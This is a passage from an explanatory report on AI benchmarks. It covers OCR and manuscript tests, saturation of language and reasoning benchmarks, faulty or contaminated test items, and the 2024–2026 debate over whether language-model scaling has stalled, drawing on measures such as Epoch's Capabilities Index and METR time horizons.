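|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 96.9 | 87.2 | 69.1 |
| OvisOCR2 | 96.5 | 81.5 | 66.5 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 96.3 | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| GLM-OCR | 95.2 | 68.7 | 58.3 |
| FireRed-OCR | 93.3 | 70.8 | 57.4 |

PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 is less than a point behind TeleOCR on OmniDocBench but almost 23 points behind on the clean new pages, where it also falls below FireRed-OCR. On ImageNet, new photographs lowered every model's score but barely changed the ranking. The change in ranking here suggests that part of some systems' OmniDocBench scores comes from tuning to the benchmark's page types or formatting rules. The new pages also differ in content, and language models wrote them, so tuning may not fully explain the change.

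Scores on PureDocBench are still well below the maximum but have improved steadily. The best 2025 release in the comparison, FD-RL from November, averages 73.9 over the three kinds of image, while GLM-5.3-Flash, from August 2026, averages 79.7. On real captures, the best score rose from 67.0 to 75.7 over roughly the same period, closing about a quarter of the gap to 100. General-purpose models' scores also fell less than those of specialised models when image quality dropped.

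Two other well-known tests are less informative about the trend. olmOCR-Bench uses simple checks, such as whether a certain sentence appears in the output. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) cites a score of 82.3% for olmOCR 2, averaged over eight categories with scores from 48.3% to 99.7%. The average doesn't show that olmOCR 2 has almost no room to improve in one category and still fails more than half the checks in another.

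The top score on OCRBench, a test of 1,000 questions about text in images, rose from 736 for GPT-4o to 931 for a large Qwen3.5 model in 2026. Its successor, OCRBench v2, has 10,000 questions. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) reports that a much smaller Qwen3.5 model gets 85.0% on the old test but only 54.1% in English and 61.0% in Chinese on the new one.

Many of the questions require locating text or reasoning about it, so these low scores do not necessarily reflect poor reading. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, which is built mainly to transcribe, gets only 23.8% in English.

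### Old manuscripts and rare scripts

Historical handwriting is the hardest area to judge, because most projects test on their own manuscripts. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) cites 2024 character error rates of 5 to 7% for English manuscripts of the 18th and 19th centuries. *Reading the Registers of Honorius III without Manual Line Transcription* (October 2026) reported 7.8% for medieval papal registers. The registers are some 500 years older and in a different language and script, so the higher error rate does not mean that progress has stopped.

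Training on similar material helped considerably with the papal registers. A general recogniser for medieval handwriting got 19.5% of characters wrong on the same pages, two and a half times as many as the one trained on the registers. Both figures leave out lines where the program could not match its reading to the reference text, so the true error rates are higher.

Averages also hide large differences between writers and between languages. In historical Arabic manuscripts, *Does a Modern-Handwriting Warm-Up Help Historical Arabic OCR?* (2026) found that the same model misread 10.5% of characters in a line of clear, modern-looking handwriting and 72.2% in an ornate one. *CHURRO* covers handwriting in 21 groups of languages, and a combination of commercial OCR and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.4 out of 100 for similarity to the correct text in Italian, but 5.8 in Japanese. If researchers keep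 testing new systems on a shared collection like this, the results could reveal a trend.

The specialised models tested so far still mostly fail on scripts with little training data. On *GlotOCR Bench* (2026), five such models read 8 to 16% of the samples correctly, averaged over scripts. LightOnOCR-2 produced output in the wrong script 79% of the time. The best of the five, dots.ocr, returned nothing in 42% of cases, a failure that is easy to detect.

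Larger general-purpose models have a similar problem with ancient Chinese writing. On *Ancient-Bench* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored 90.3 for similarity to the correct text on printed editions, 27.5 on bronze inscriptions and 8.7 on oracle bones, which carry some of the earliest Chinese characters. Both benchmarks date from 2026 and give only one round of scores, so they show how much these systems cannot yet read but not how fast they are improving.

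## Language and reasoning tests: saturated scores and stalled scores

Researchers test large language models with exam questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks. Many of these benchmarks have saturated faster than Switchboard or ImageNet did, and their scores have levelled off for quite different reasons.

### A succession of harder tests

GLUE, published in 2018, combined several tests of how well a program understands English sentences. SuperGLUE, a harder set, came out a year later. MMLU followed in 2020 with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 fields, from chemistry to philosophy. MMLU-Pro has ten possible answers per question instead of MMLU's four, so lucky guesses are rarer.

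GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of academic subjects. FrontierMath is a collection of advanced mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The hardest part of FrontierMath is Tier 4.

| Test | Launched | Best scores | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 2018 | – | Harder successor after a year |
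| SuperGLUE | 2019 | – | Models now at or above the human baseline |
| MMLU | 2020 | – | Harder version after four years; models now at or above the human baseline |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 38.8% (2023), 93% (2025) | Models passed the experts' 81.2% after about a year |
| MMLU-Pro | 2024 | 91.2% (early 2026) | Top 15 models within about 4 points after two years |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | Under 10% (models of 2024), 38.3% (2025) | Gained about 30 points in a year |
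| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 2025 | About 5% (July 2025), 97.6% (September 2026) | Saturated after 14 months |

Most of these scores come from Stanford HAI. The Tier 4 scores come from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

A newer test can show differences between models that an older one doesn't show. Stanford HAI gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which scored about 1 point apart on MMLU but 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro.

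The fast rise on Humanity's Last Exam is harder to interpret. Its creators built it to be hard for AI, so the starting score was low partly by design. The 38.3% score also dates from 2025, which is too old to show how much further scores can rise.

Corrections to the test explain very little of the rise in Tier 4 scores, although the early and later scores come from different versions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The early score of about 5% was two or three problems out of 50. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best system at the time would have solved only about 9% of the rest. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, solved 42 of the 43 problems in the revised version.

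### A saturation index for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues studied how common saturation is and which kinds of benchmark resist it. They reviewed 61 reports that large AI developers published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025. These reports used 190 benchmarks. The team kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and reasonably current leaderboards. They then added others to cover more languages and formats, for a final set of 60.

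For each benchmark, they compared the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's, s₅. They divided the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

S = exp(−R²)

The saturation index, S, is 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score (R = 0), and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to chance. The study calls an index of 0.9 or more "very high", 0.7 to 0.9 "high" and 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate".

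In the study, m stands for the size of the test and equals the square root of the number of items, n. The benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using n itself would give the largest ones such small standard errors that they would almost never count as saturated.

This choice has a large effect. Suppose a test has 10,000 items and the first and fifth models score 92% and 90%. Then m is 100, and the standard error of the gap is

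√(0.92 × 0.08/100 + 0.90 × 0.10/100) ≈ 0.040,

or about 4 points. R is 0.02/0.040, or about 0.49, and S is about 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With the full 10,000 items, the standard error is only 0.4 points. R rises to 4.9 and S falls to less than one in a billion. The same two scores thus indicate either high saturation or none at all.

By ordinary statistics, the full count is closer to the truth in this example, because a lead of five standard errors is very unlikely to be luck. The first model is almost certainly better at questions of this kind. The formula also treats the models as if they had answered different questions, so comparing them item by item, as Yadav and Bottou did with handwritten digits, would usually detect even smaller differences.

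A wider margin may still be justified, because scores depend on more than which questions a test contains. Stanford HAI reports that MMLU scores vary by 4 to 5% with the wording of the instructions, so a real 2-point lead under one set of instructions can disappear under another. But the square root is a compromise between ignoring test size and using it in full, and the study did not derive it from measurements of this variation.

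With these settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9. The count depends heavily on the settings. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although most of the others moved just one band and the ranking changed little (rank correlation 0.92). The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank benchmarks by saturation, but the evidence that nearly half are saturated is much weaker.

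*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), by other researchers, uses the index with the same default settings and adds seven benchmarks for writing. Scores for writing often come from human or AI judges, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that such scores need a different estimate of uncertainty.

### Which benchmarks last longer

Age and test size had the most consistent links with saturation in the study's combined analysis of all the factors. Age alone had a small effect. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had an index of at least 0.7, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant.

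The link between the index and test size is partly built into the formula, so some of it would appear even if the gaps between models had nothing to do with test size. If the first and fifth models score 92% and 90%, the index is 0.98 on a test of 100 items and 0.78 on a test of 10,000. Larger tests do separate models better, so the advice to build them is sound.

Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but they were also older, and the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age. English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, which were on average 16 months younger. The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between multiple-choice tests and tests with free-form answers.

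The public benchmarks in the study and the private ones, whose questions the public cannot see, had similar levels of saturation. This is the most surprising finding, because secrecy should prevent developers from training a model on the test questions. Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy alone.

But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%, so the study could have missed a very large benefit from privacy. Its advice may still be right for another reason, since developers can train a model on similar questions without seeing the hidden ones.

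Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. The study names ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as one that resisted saturation despite long exposure, but models have since nearly solved the original version.

The sample also limits how far these findings extend. The researchers needed recent scores from several models, so they left out benchmarks that developers had stopped reporting, some of which may have been the most saturated.

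### Why a high index does not mean a finished test

The index measures only how tightly the top scores cluster, so it does not distinguish saturation, where scores stall near a benchmark's ceiling, from stagnation, where they stall well below it. Akhtar and colleagues rarely had an independent estimate of the ceiling, so they used the best observed score instead, which puts the best model at the ceiling whether it scores 99% or 40%.

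In fact, the index can be higher for a test that models do badly on. These are the results for the same 2-point gap on a test of 10,000 items:

| First and fifth scores | Saturation index | Study's label |
|---|---|---|
| 99% and 97% | 0.36 | Moderate |
| 92% and 90% | 0.78 | High |
| 40% and 38% | 0.92 | Very high |

Chance affects scores most when they are near 50%, so a 2-point gap there is weaker evidence of a real difference than it is near 100%. As a result, models that fail 60% of the questions appear to have saturated the test more than models that fail 1%.

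In the study, MATH-500 and LiveBench both have an index above 0.9, but only MATH-500 is close to its maximum score. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. GPT-2 scored 6.9% on it in the original paper, and the top five models now score between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. LiveBench, whose creators regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99, but its best models score only about 79%, so it may have about 20 points of room left.

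The study interprets LiveBench as a sign of stagnation. The index alone cannot support this, because it compares models at a single moment and does not track change over time. If five companies' models improve at the same pace, their scores stay close together however fast that pace is.

Scores can keep rising after a benchmark reaches a high index, as they did on GPQA Diamond. In the study's data, the first- and fifth-ranked models scored 87.7% and 82.9%, which gives an index of about 0.8. Stanford HAI reports a best score of 93% by the end of 2025. The increase from 87.7% to 93% removed more than 40% of the remaining errors, although the two scores come from different evaluators.

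A similar thing happened on Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one, which the site turns into chess-style ratings. According to Stanford HAI, the top rating rose from 1,322 in early 2023 to 1,503 in March 2026. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions of its report, the gap between the first and fourth companies shrank from about 97 points to 22. Under the usual chess formula, a model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of votes, so the leading models had become hard to tell apart. They were all still clearly ahead of the best model of early 2023, which the top model, with its 181-point lead, would beat in about 74% of votes.

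Arena ratings have their own weakness, because companies can tune their models to please voters. The example still shows that close competition does not imply a lack of progress, and that a saturation index cannot tell the two apart.

### ARC-AGI, a stall that ended

The original ARC-AGI benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a better example of a test on which models had stalled. It dates from 2019 and tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, a task in which factual knowledge helps little. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, with the same rule turning the first grid of each pair into the second, and the system has to apply that rule to a new grid.

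For years the best scores on the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark stayed far below the maximum, even as language models grew much larger and improved quickly on other tests. Scores rose sharply only when reasoning models arrived, which developers train to work through many intermediate steps before answering. The foundation has since verified scores of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

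These later scores rule out faulty puzzles as the main cause of the long flat stretch, because systems can reach 98% on the test. Scores stayed flat until a new method could solve puzzles that the existing methods could not. Akhtar and colleagues similarly write that stagnation at a low score may end with a shift to reasoning models or to models that use tools.

The successor, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025 with harder puzzles. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%, up from 45.1% for an earlier preview version. Stanford HAI's chart of the top 15 results also shows that a model's score depends heavily on how people run it. GPT-5.2 scored 43.3% with a high reasoning setting, 52.9% with an even higher one, and 72.9% in a version that refined its answers.

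ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It tests systems in interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best score at launch was 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with different supporting software, which used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's working memory. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The 37-point gap came entirely from the software around the model. A low score on such a test can therefore mean that nobody has yet found a good way to run a capable model.

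The three versions of ARC-AGI stayed difficult for very different lengths of time. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for about five years, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to more than half of the available points in six months. The long flat stretch on the first test was a poor guide to how long later versions would stay difficult.

### SWE-bench Verified, a faulty test

SWE-bench tests programming. Each task gives a model the code of a real software project and a description of a reported problem, and the model has to write a fix. Automatic tests then check whether the fix works. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people checked for fairness.

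In February 2026 the best models had similar scores. Stanford HAI reports scores from 70.8% to 76.8% for ten models that used the same supporting software. First and fifth place were 4 points apart, which gives a saturation index of 0.91. This gap is not statistically significant, even when the formula uses all 500 items.

The same report mentions a rise to "close to 100%" in 2025. That figure appears to be a percentage of the human baseline, because no model on the report's chart of raw scores exceeds 76.8%.

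Almost a quarter of the tasks were still unsolved, and faulty tests may partly explain what looked like a limit in the models' ability. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The Decoder described the findings in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

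That share amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass the tests for these tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best model would have been 7 points below that rather than 23 points below 100%. This is a rough estimate, because a correct solution may sometimes pass a faulty test by luck, and the tasks that OpenAI did not examine may also have faults.

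The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that reproduces the original fix can pass even a test that unfairly rejects other correct solutions. Faulty tests lower scores and exposure to the answers raises them, so a score could rise or fall without any change in programming ability. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of progress in coding.

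### How common invalid questions are

Benchmarks other than SWE-bench Verified also contain flawed questions. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find invalid questions without reading every item. They counted a question as invalid if it was ambiguous, the answer key was wrong, or the grading program marked correct answers as wrong.

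Their method starts from a common model of exams, in which the chance that a test taker answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z)),

where θ is the test taker's ability and z is the question's difficulty. If this model holds, a more capable test taker has a better chance on every question. Language models that get one question right should then also tend to get the others right. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, something may be wrong with it.

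The researchers applied this test to the answers of 40 to 91 language models on each of nine benchmarks. They ranked the questions by how suspicious they looked, and experts checked the top 50 in each benchmark. This review was essential because the method can also flag a sound question that tests an unusual skill.

| Benchmark | Questions | Invalid among the 50 checked | Minimum share of all questions |
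|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 997 | 42 | 4.2% |
| MMLU, five mixed subjects | 565 | 31 | 5.5% |
| ThaiExam | 560 | 26 | 4.6% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 998 | 23 | 2.3% |
| AIR-Bench (AI safety) | 5,693 | 9 | 0.2% |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 252 | 6 | 2.4% |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 261 | 6 | 2.3% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |
| MMLU, high school mathematics | 271 | 2 | 0.7% |

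Stanford HAI reports the numbers in the third column as percentages and concludes that up to 42% of the questions in widely used benchmarks are invalid. This seems to be a misreading, because each of the 50 questions accounts for 2%, which makes values such as 9%, 23% and 31% impossible. On GSM8K, 42 invalid questions out of 50 is 84%, which matches the highest rate in the original paper. Either way, these rates apply only to the most suspicious questions. Nobody checked the remaining questions in this review, so the last column of the table gives a lower limit for each whole benchmark.

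GSM8K has been checked more thoroughly. Earlier annotators marked 88 of the 997 questions as ambiguous or wrongly answered, and the new review found 16 more invalid ones, for a total of about 10%. In one question, the answer key gave the wrong total for four sums of money. In another, the program rejected "$7.00" because the key had "7".

Grading faults of this kind can outnumber faulty questions. Truong and colleagues found problems with about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, but 28 of those were valid questions with unreliable grading. A better grading program would fix those 28 without changing the questions.

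Other faults came from copying questions out of their original setting. Some medical questions asked about a photograph that the benchmark did not include. In the Thai exams, a program that converted scanned pages to text misread the numeral seven as a three, which removed the right answer from the options.

Such faults can greatly change a model's ranking. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ranked third from last on GSM8K before the earlier revision and second after it. Anyone who followed progress on the original version could have concluded that reasoning models were no better at school mathematics than older models.

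### Contamination

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, appear in a system's training data. Public benchmarks are especially prone to it because developers collect much of their training text from the internet. Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which Balloccu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples.

It is harder to say how much this raises scores. In an extreme experiment from 2023, Rylan Schaeffer trained a model on the test data, and it scored almost perfectly. Ordinary contamination is weaker, because a test item may appear only once among billions of sentences. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found that large parts of three mathematics and programming benchmarks had appeared in the training data of Pythia, a family of open models, but that this had no measurable effect on the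 scores.

Contamination also varies widely between benchmarks. *BenchMarker* (2026), a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, flagged contamination in 38% of the questions in ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. It flagged 17% in the algebra test AQuA, 6% in CommonsenseQA and close to 0% in HellaSwag.

If contamination strongly affected scores, models should do better on the flagged questions than on the rest. They did in ARC, but in AQuA and CommonsenseQA they did slightly worse. This may be because models do not memorize most of their training data, or because the tool flags questions that only resemble text on the internet.

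These results make contamination an unreliable explanation for a high score unless someone has measured its effect on that benchmark. Contamination is also difficult to rule out. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, concludes that no single method detects every kind. A search for exact copies, for example, can miss a paraphrased or translated question. A clean result applies only to the models tested, because later models may train on text that includes the questions.

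## The claim that large language models stopped improving, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that the leading AI companies were getting less than they had hoped from their newest and largest language models. Critics have declared the technology stalled several times since, most loudly after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Over the same two years, the main measures of general capability kept rising. Much of the disagreement is about what "scaling" means and what people should have expected from it.

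### What scaling buys

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text containing trillions of them. In post-training, developers train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Scaling originally meant using more computation, text and parameters (the network's adjustable weights) in pre-training.

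As developers add computation, the prediction error falls along a smooth curve:

L = E + a · C^(−b)

Here L is the average prediction error and C is the number of operations used in training. Researchers estimate the constants a, b and E from smaller experiments. E is the part of the error that no model can remove, because the first half of a sentence doesn't always determine how it ends. It limits progress as wrong labels do on ImageNet.

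The exponent b is small. If it were 0.05, for example, removing 10% of the avoidable error would take (1/0.9)^(1/0.05), or about 8, times as much computation. Removing 10% of the remaining error would bring the total to about 68 times the original amount, and a third such reduction would bring it to about 560 times. Thompson and colleagues found a curve of the same shape for ImageNet.

Diminishing returns have therefore been part of scaling from the start, so they are not evidence of a stall. To show a stall, one would need to find that models now perform worse than the scaling curve predicts, or that developers can no longer get the computation or text for the next step. Computing power has kept growing so far, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022 according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate it grows eightfold in about 21 months, although the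 figure covers more than any single training run.

A small fall in prediction error can also make a large practical difference. If a single mistake ruins a task, a model that gets 2% of steps wrong has an even chance of completing a task of 34 steps. At 1% it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, and at 0.5% about 138. Each halving of the error doubles the length of task the model can finish, so a slow and increasingly expensive fall in error can appear as exponential growth in task length. Errors in predicting text don't translate this neatly into mistakes on tasks, but the example shows how models can progress quickly despite sharply diminishing returns.

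### Disappointing training runs in late 2024

The Information reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's expectations and that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble with their next models. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

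Both reports relied on unnamed insiders, and neither gave the new models' prediction errors, so readers could not tell whether the models had improved less than the scaling curve predicted or the companies had hoped for more than it predicted. A company that increases its training computation tenfold should expect a modest drop in error, which may well disappoint managers who remember the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

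Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, was the most prominent person to speak on the record. He told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had levelled off, and that the field was back in "the age of wonder and discovery". At a research conference in December 2024 he said that pre-training as people knew it would "unquestionably end" because of a shortage of data, since computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

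Sutskever did not predict that AI would stop improving. In the same talk he named several possible successors to pre-training, including training models on text generated by models and letting them compute for longer before they answer.

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that developers would be using practically all public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Stanford HAI finds that generated text is still not replacing real data in pre-training, though better data selection and better post-training look promising.

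Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, took the news reports as confirmation. He wrote that language models had "reached a point of diminishing returns". Returns were diminishing, as they already had been in 2020. His more interesting argument is that neural networks fail when a problem differs too much from their training data, and that more data and computation will not fix this. If he is right, scores could rise for years on familiar kinds of problem while reliability on unfamiliar ones hardly improved.

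### The reception of GPT-5

The critics' case looked strongest after the launch of GPT-5. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* describes a disappointing launch in which the model made only marginal benchmark gains over its predecessor and many users found it worse to talk to. Marcus called GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. Confidence recovered somewhat in November 2025, when Google released its Gemini 3 models.

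GPT-5 disappointed people partly because its name led them to expect a whole new generation. OpenAI had released several reasoning models since GPT-4, so users already had much of the improvement. When a company releases models more often, each one improves less on the last, even if the yearly pace is unchanged.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, told The Guardian there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", with a financial crash to follow, but he called this a minority scenario. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes that advanced AI will need an entirely different kind of model, which learns from physical data instead of only language. His view does not imply that language models have stopped improving, because a method can keep improving for a long time without ever leading to human-level AI.

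### Smaller models and the cost of scale

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who has led research at the AI company Cohere, made the most careful version of the argument in her essay "On the Slow Death of Scaling". She questions whether making models bigger is still a dependable way to make them better. One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta that outperformed Falcon 180B, a leading open model of 2023 with 180 billion parameters, about 22 times as many.

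The example is weaker than the ratio of 22 suggests, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so Llama 3 8B used about a fifth as much as Falcon. Much of the apparent success of small models comes from shifting computation from parameters to data. Still, getting better results from a fifth of the computation is a real gain in method, which supports Hooker's main point.

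Newer comparisons show similar results. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. This evidence is limited, since a small model can do well on popular tests and still know much less than a large one. The price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, also fell from about $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026).

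If a given level of performance takes less and less compute, then size is a poor guide to capability, as Hooker argues. But more efficient methods also help whoever builds the largest models, because the same amount of compute then produces a better model. Her evidence shows that scale is not the only source of progress, but it doesn't show that adding scale to the newest methods has stopped working.

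The third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published on 10 November 2026, brought similar doubts to a wider audience. AI100 is a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, by Ana Maria Constantin (2026) for The Next Web, summarises the panel's view that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years, but that new high-quality data is now running short and computation for the most capable models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Hooker was one of the panel's 12 members, so the report and her essay are not fully independent opinions.

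Calling the spending "too much" is a judgement about whether it will pay off, since the companies have so far been able to fund it. Entrepreneur Middle East puts the planned capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 at more than $720 billion, nearly five times what they spent in 2023. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Landymore quotes, compares spending on this scale with the roughly $600 billion that oil and gas companies spend each year, and calls it large but not impossible. But spending cannot grow fivefold every three years for long, and if progress depends on that growth, progress will slow when spending growth slows.

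### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To tell whether the models themselves stopped improving, one needs a measure that doesn't run out when a single benchmark saturates. Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index for this purpose. The method resembles the exam model that Truong and colleagues used to find invalid questions, except that each benchmark as a whole takes the place of a question. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

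score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and k says how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI fits these numbers to a large table of models and benchmarks. No model needs to have taken every test. If some models took both an old test and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, and this puts all the models on one scale.

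Here is how two tests would behave if k were 0.2 for both, with difficulties of 140 and 160:

| Model's capability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 2% |
| 150 | 88% | 12% |
| 160 | 98% | 50% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 88% |

Capability rises by 10 points from each row to the next. Scores on the easier test rise by 38 percentage points, then 10, then less than 2. Someone who followed only that test would think progress was fading, while someone who followed only the harder test would think it was speeding up. The index avoids both mistakes as long as researchers keep adding tests hard enough for the best models.

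By this measure, progress sped up in 2024. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI uses data up to December 2025 and estimates that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024. That is roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. So the index shows one speed-up, followed by a steady pace.

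The index also helps to judge the criticism of GPT-5. The model scored 150, about 8 points more than o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, released eight months earlier. That pace of nearly 12 points a year was a little below the trend, which gives the critics slight support. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, gaining 17 points over GPT-5 in 13 months, a pace slightly above the trend.

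Epoch AI's scale has no natural unit, so the step from 150 to 160 may not be as useful, or as hard to achieve, as the step from 140 to 150. "Steady" therefore means steady on that scale. The index also has the weaknesses of its benchmarks, including contamination and tuning to popular tests. Combining many tests reduces the effect of a fault in any one of them but does not help with a problem that affects most of them.

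### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to complete them. It then runs a model on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log h − log t))),

where t is the time a person needs and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of one hour means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. It does not mean that the model works for an hour, since models often finish much faster than people.

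| Model | Date | Capabilities Index | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | – | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | – | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
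| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

METR found in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March 2026 it corrected a modelling error that had inflated recent values by up to a fifth. At the faster rate, a correction of that size equals about a month of progress, so it hardly affects the trend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, a stricter version of the measure.

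Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon grew about 60-fold, or nearly six doublings in 29 months. Many people who used GPT-5 to chat were disappointed with it, but it is hard to tell from short conversations that a model can now handle a three-hour programming task.

METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. When the model succeeds at most of the longest tasks available, the estimate depends on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR therefore gave only a lower limit for Claude Mythos Preview. If the next model also scores "at least 16 hours", the chart will look flat even if that model is much better. METR's series is strong evidence against a stall up to early 2026, but the Capabilities Index is the better guide after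 that.

### "Not plateauing"

The first conclusion of the 2026 AI Index is that AI capability "is not plateauing" but accelerating. Some of the support Stanford HAI lists for this has little to do with capability. For example, it notes that companies built over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025 and that four in five university students use generative AI, both of which could be true even if the models had stopped improving. The main programming result comes from SWE-bench Verified, a test with many faulty tasks.

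Other findings are more relevant, such as the rise in success from 12% to about 66% on OSWorld, where models operate a real computer to complete tasks. The conclusion that capability has not levelled off is sound, mainly because the Capabilities Index and the time horizons also support it. "Accelerating" is a less accurate description, because progress was faster in 2025 than in 2023 but Epoch AI's figures show no further speed-up since.

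### Less from pre-training, more from reasoning

Sutskever and the AI100 panel were talking about pre-training on ever more text, while Epoch AI and METR measure how well models perform. The two sides don't contradict each other, because since 2024 pre-training has not been the only source of improvement.

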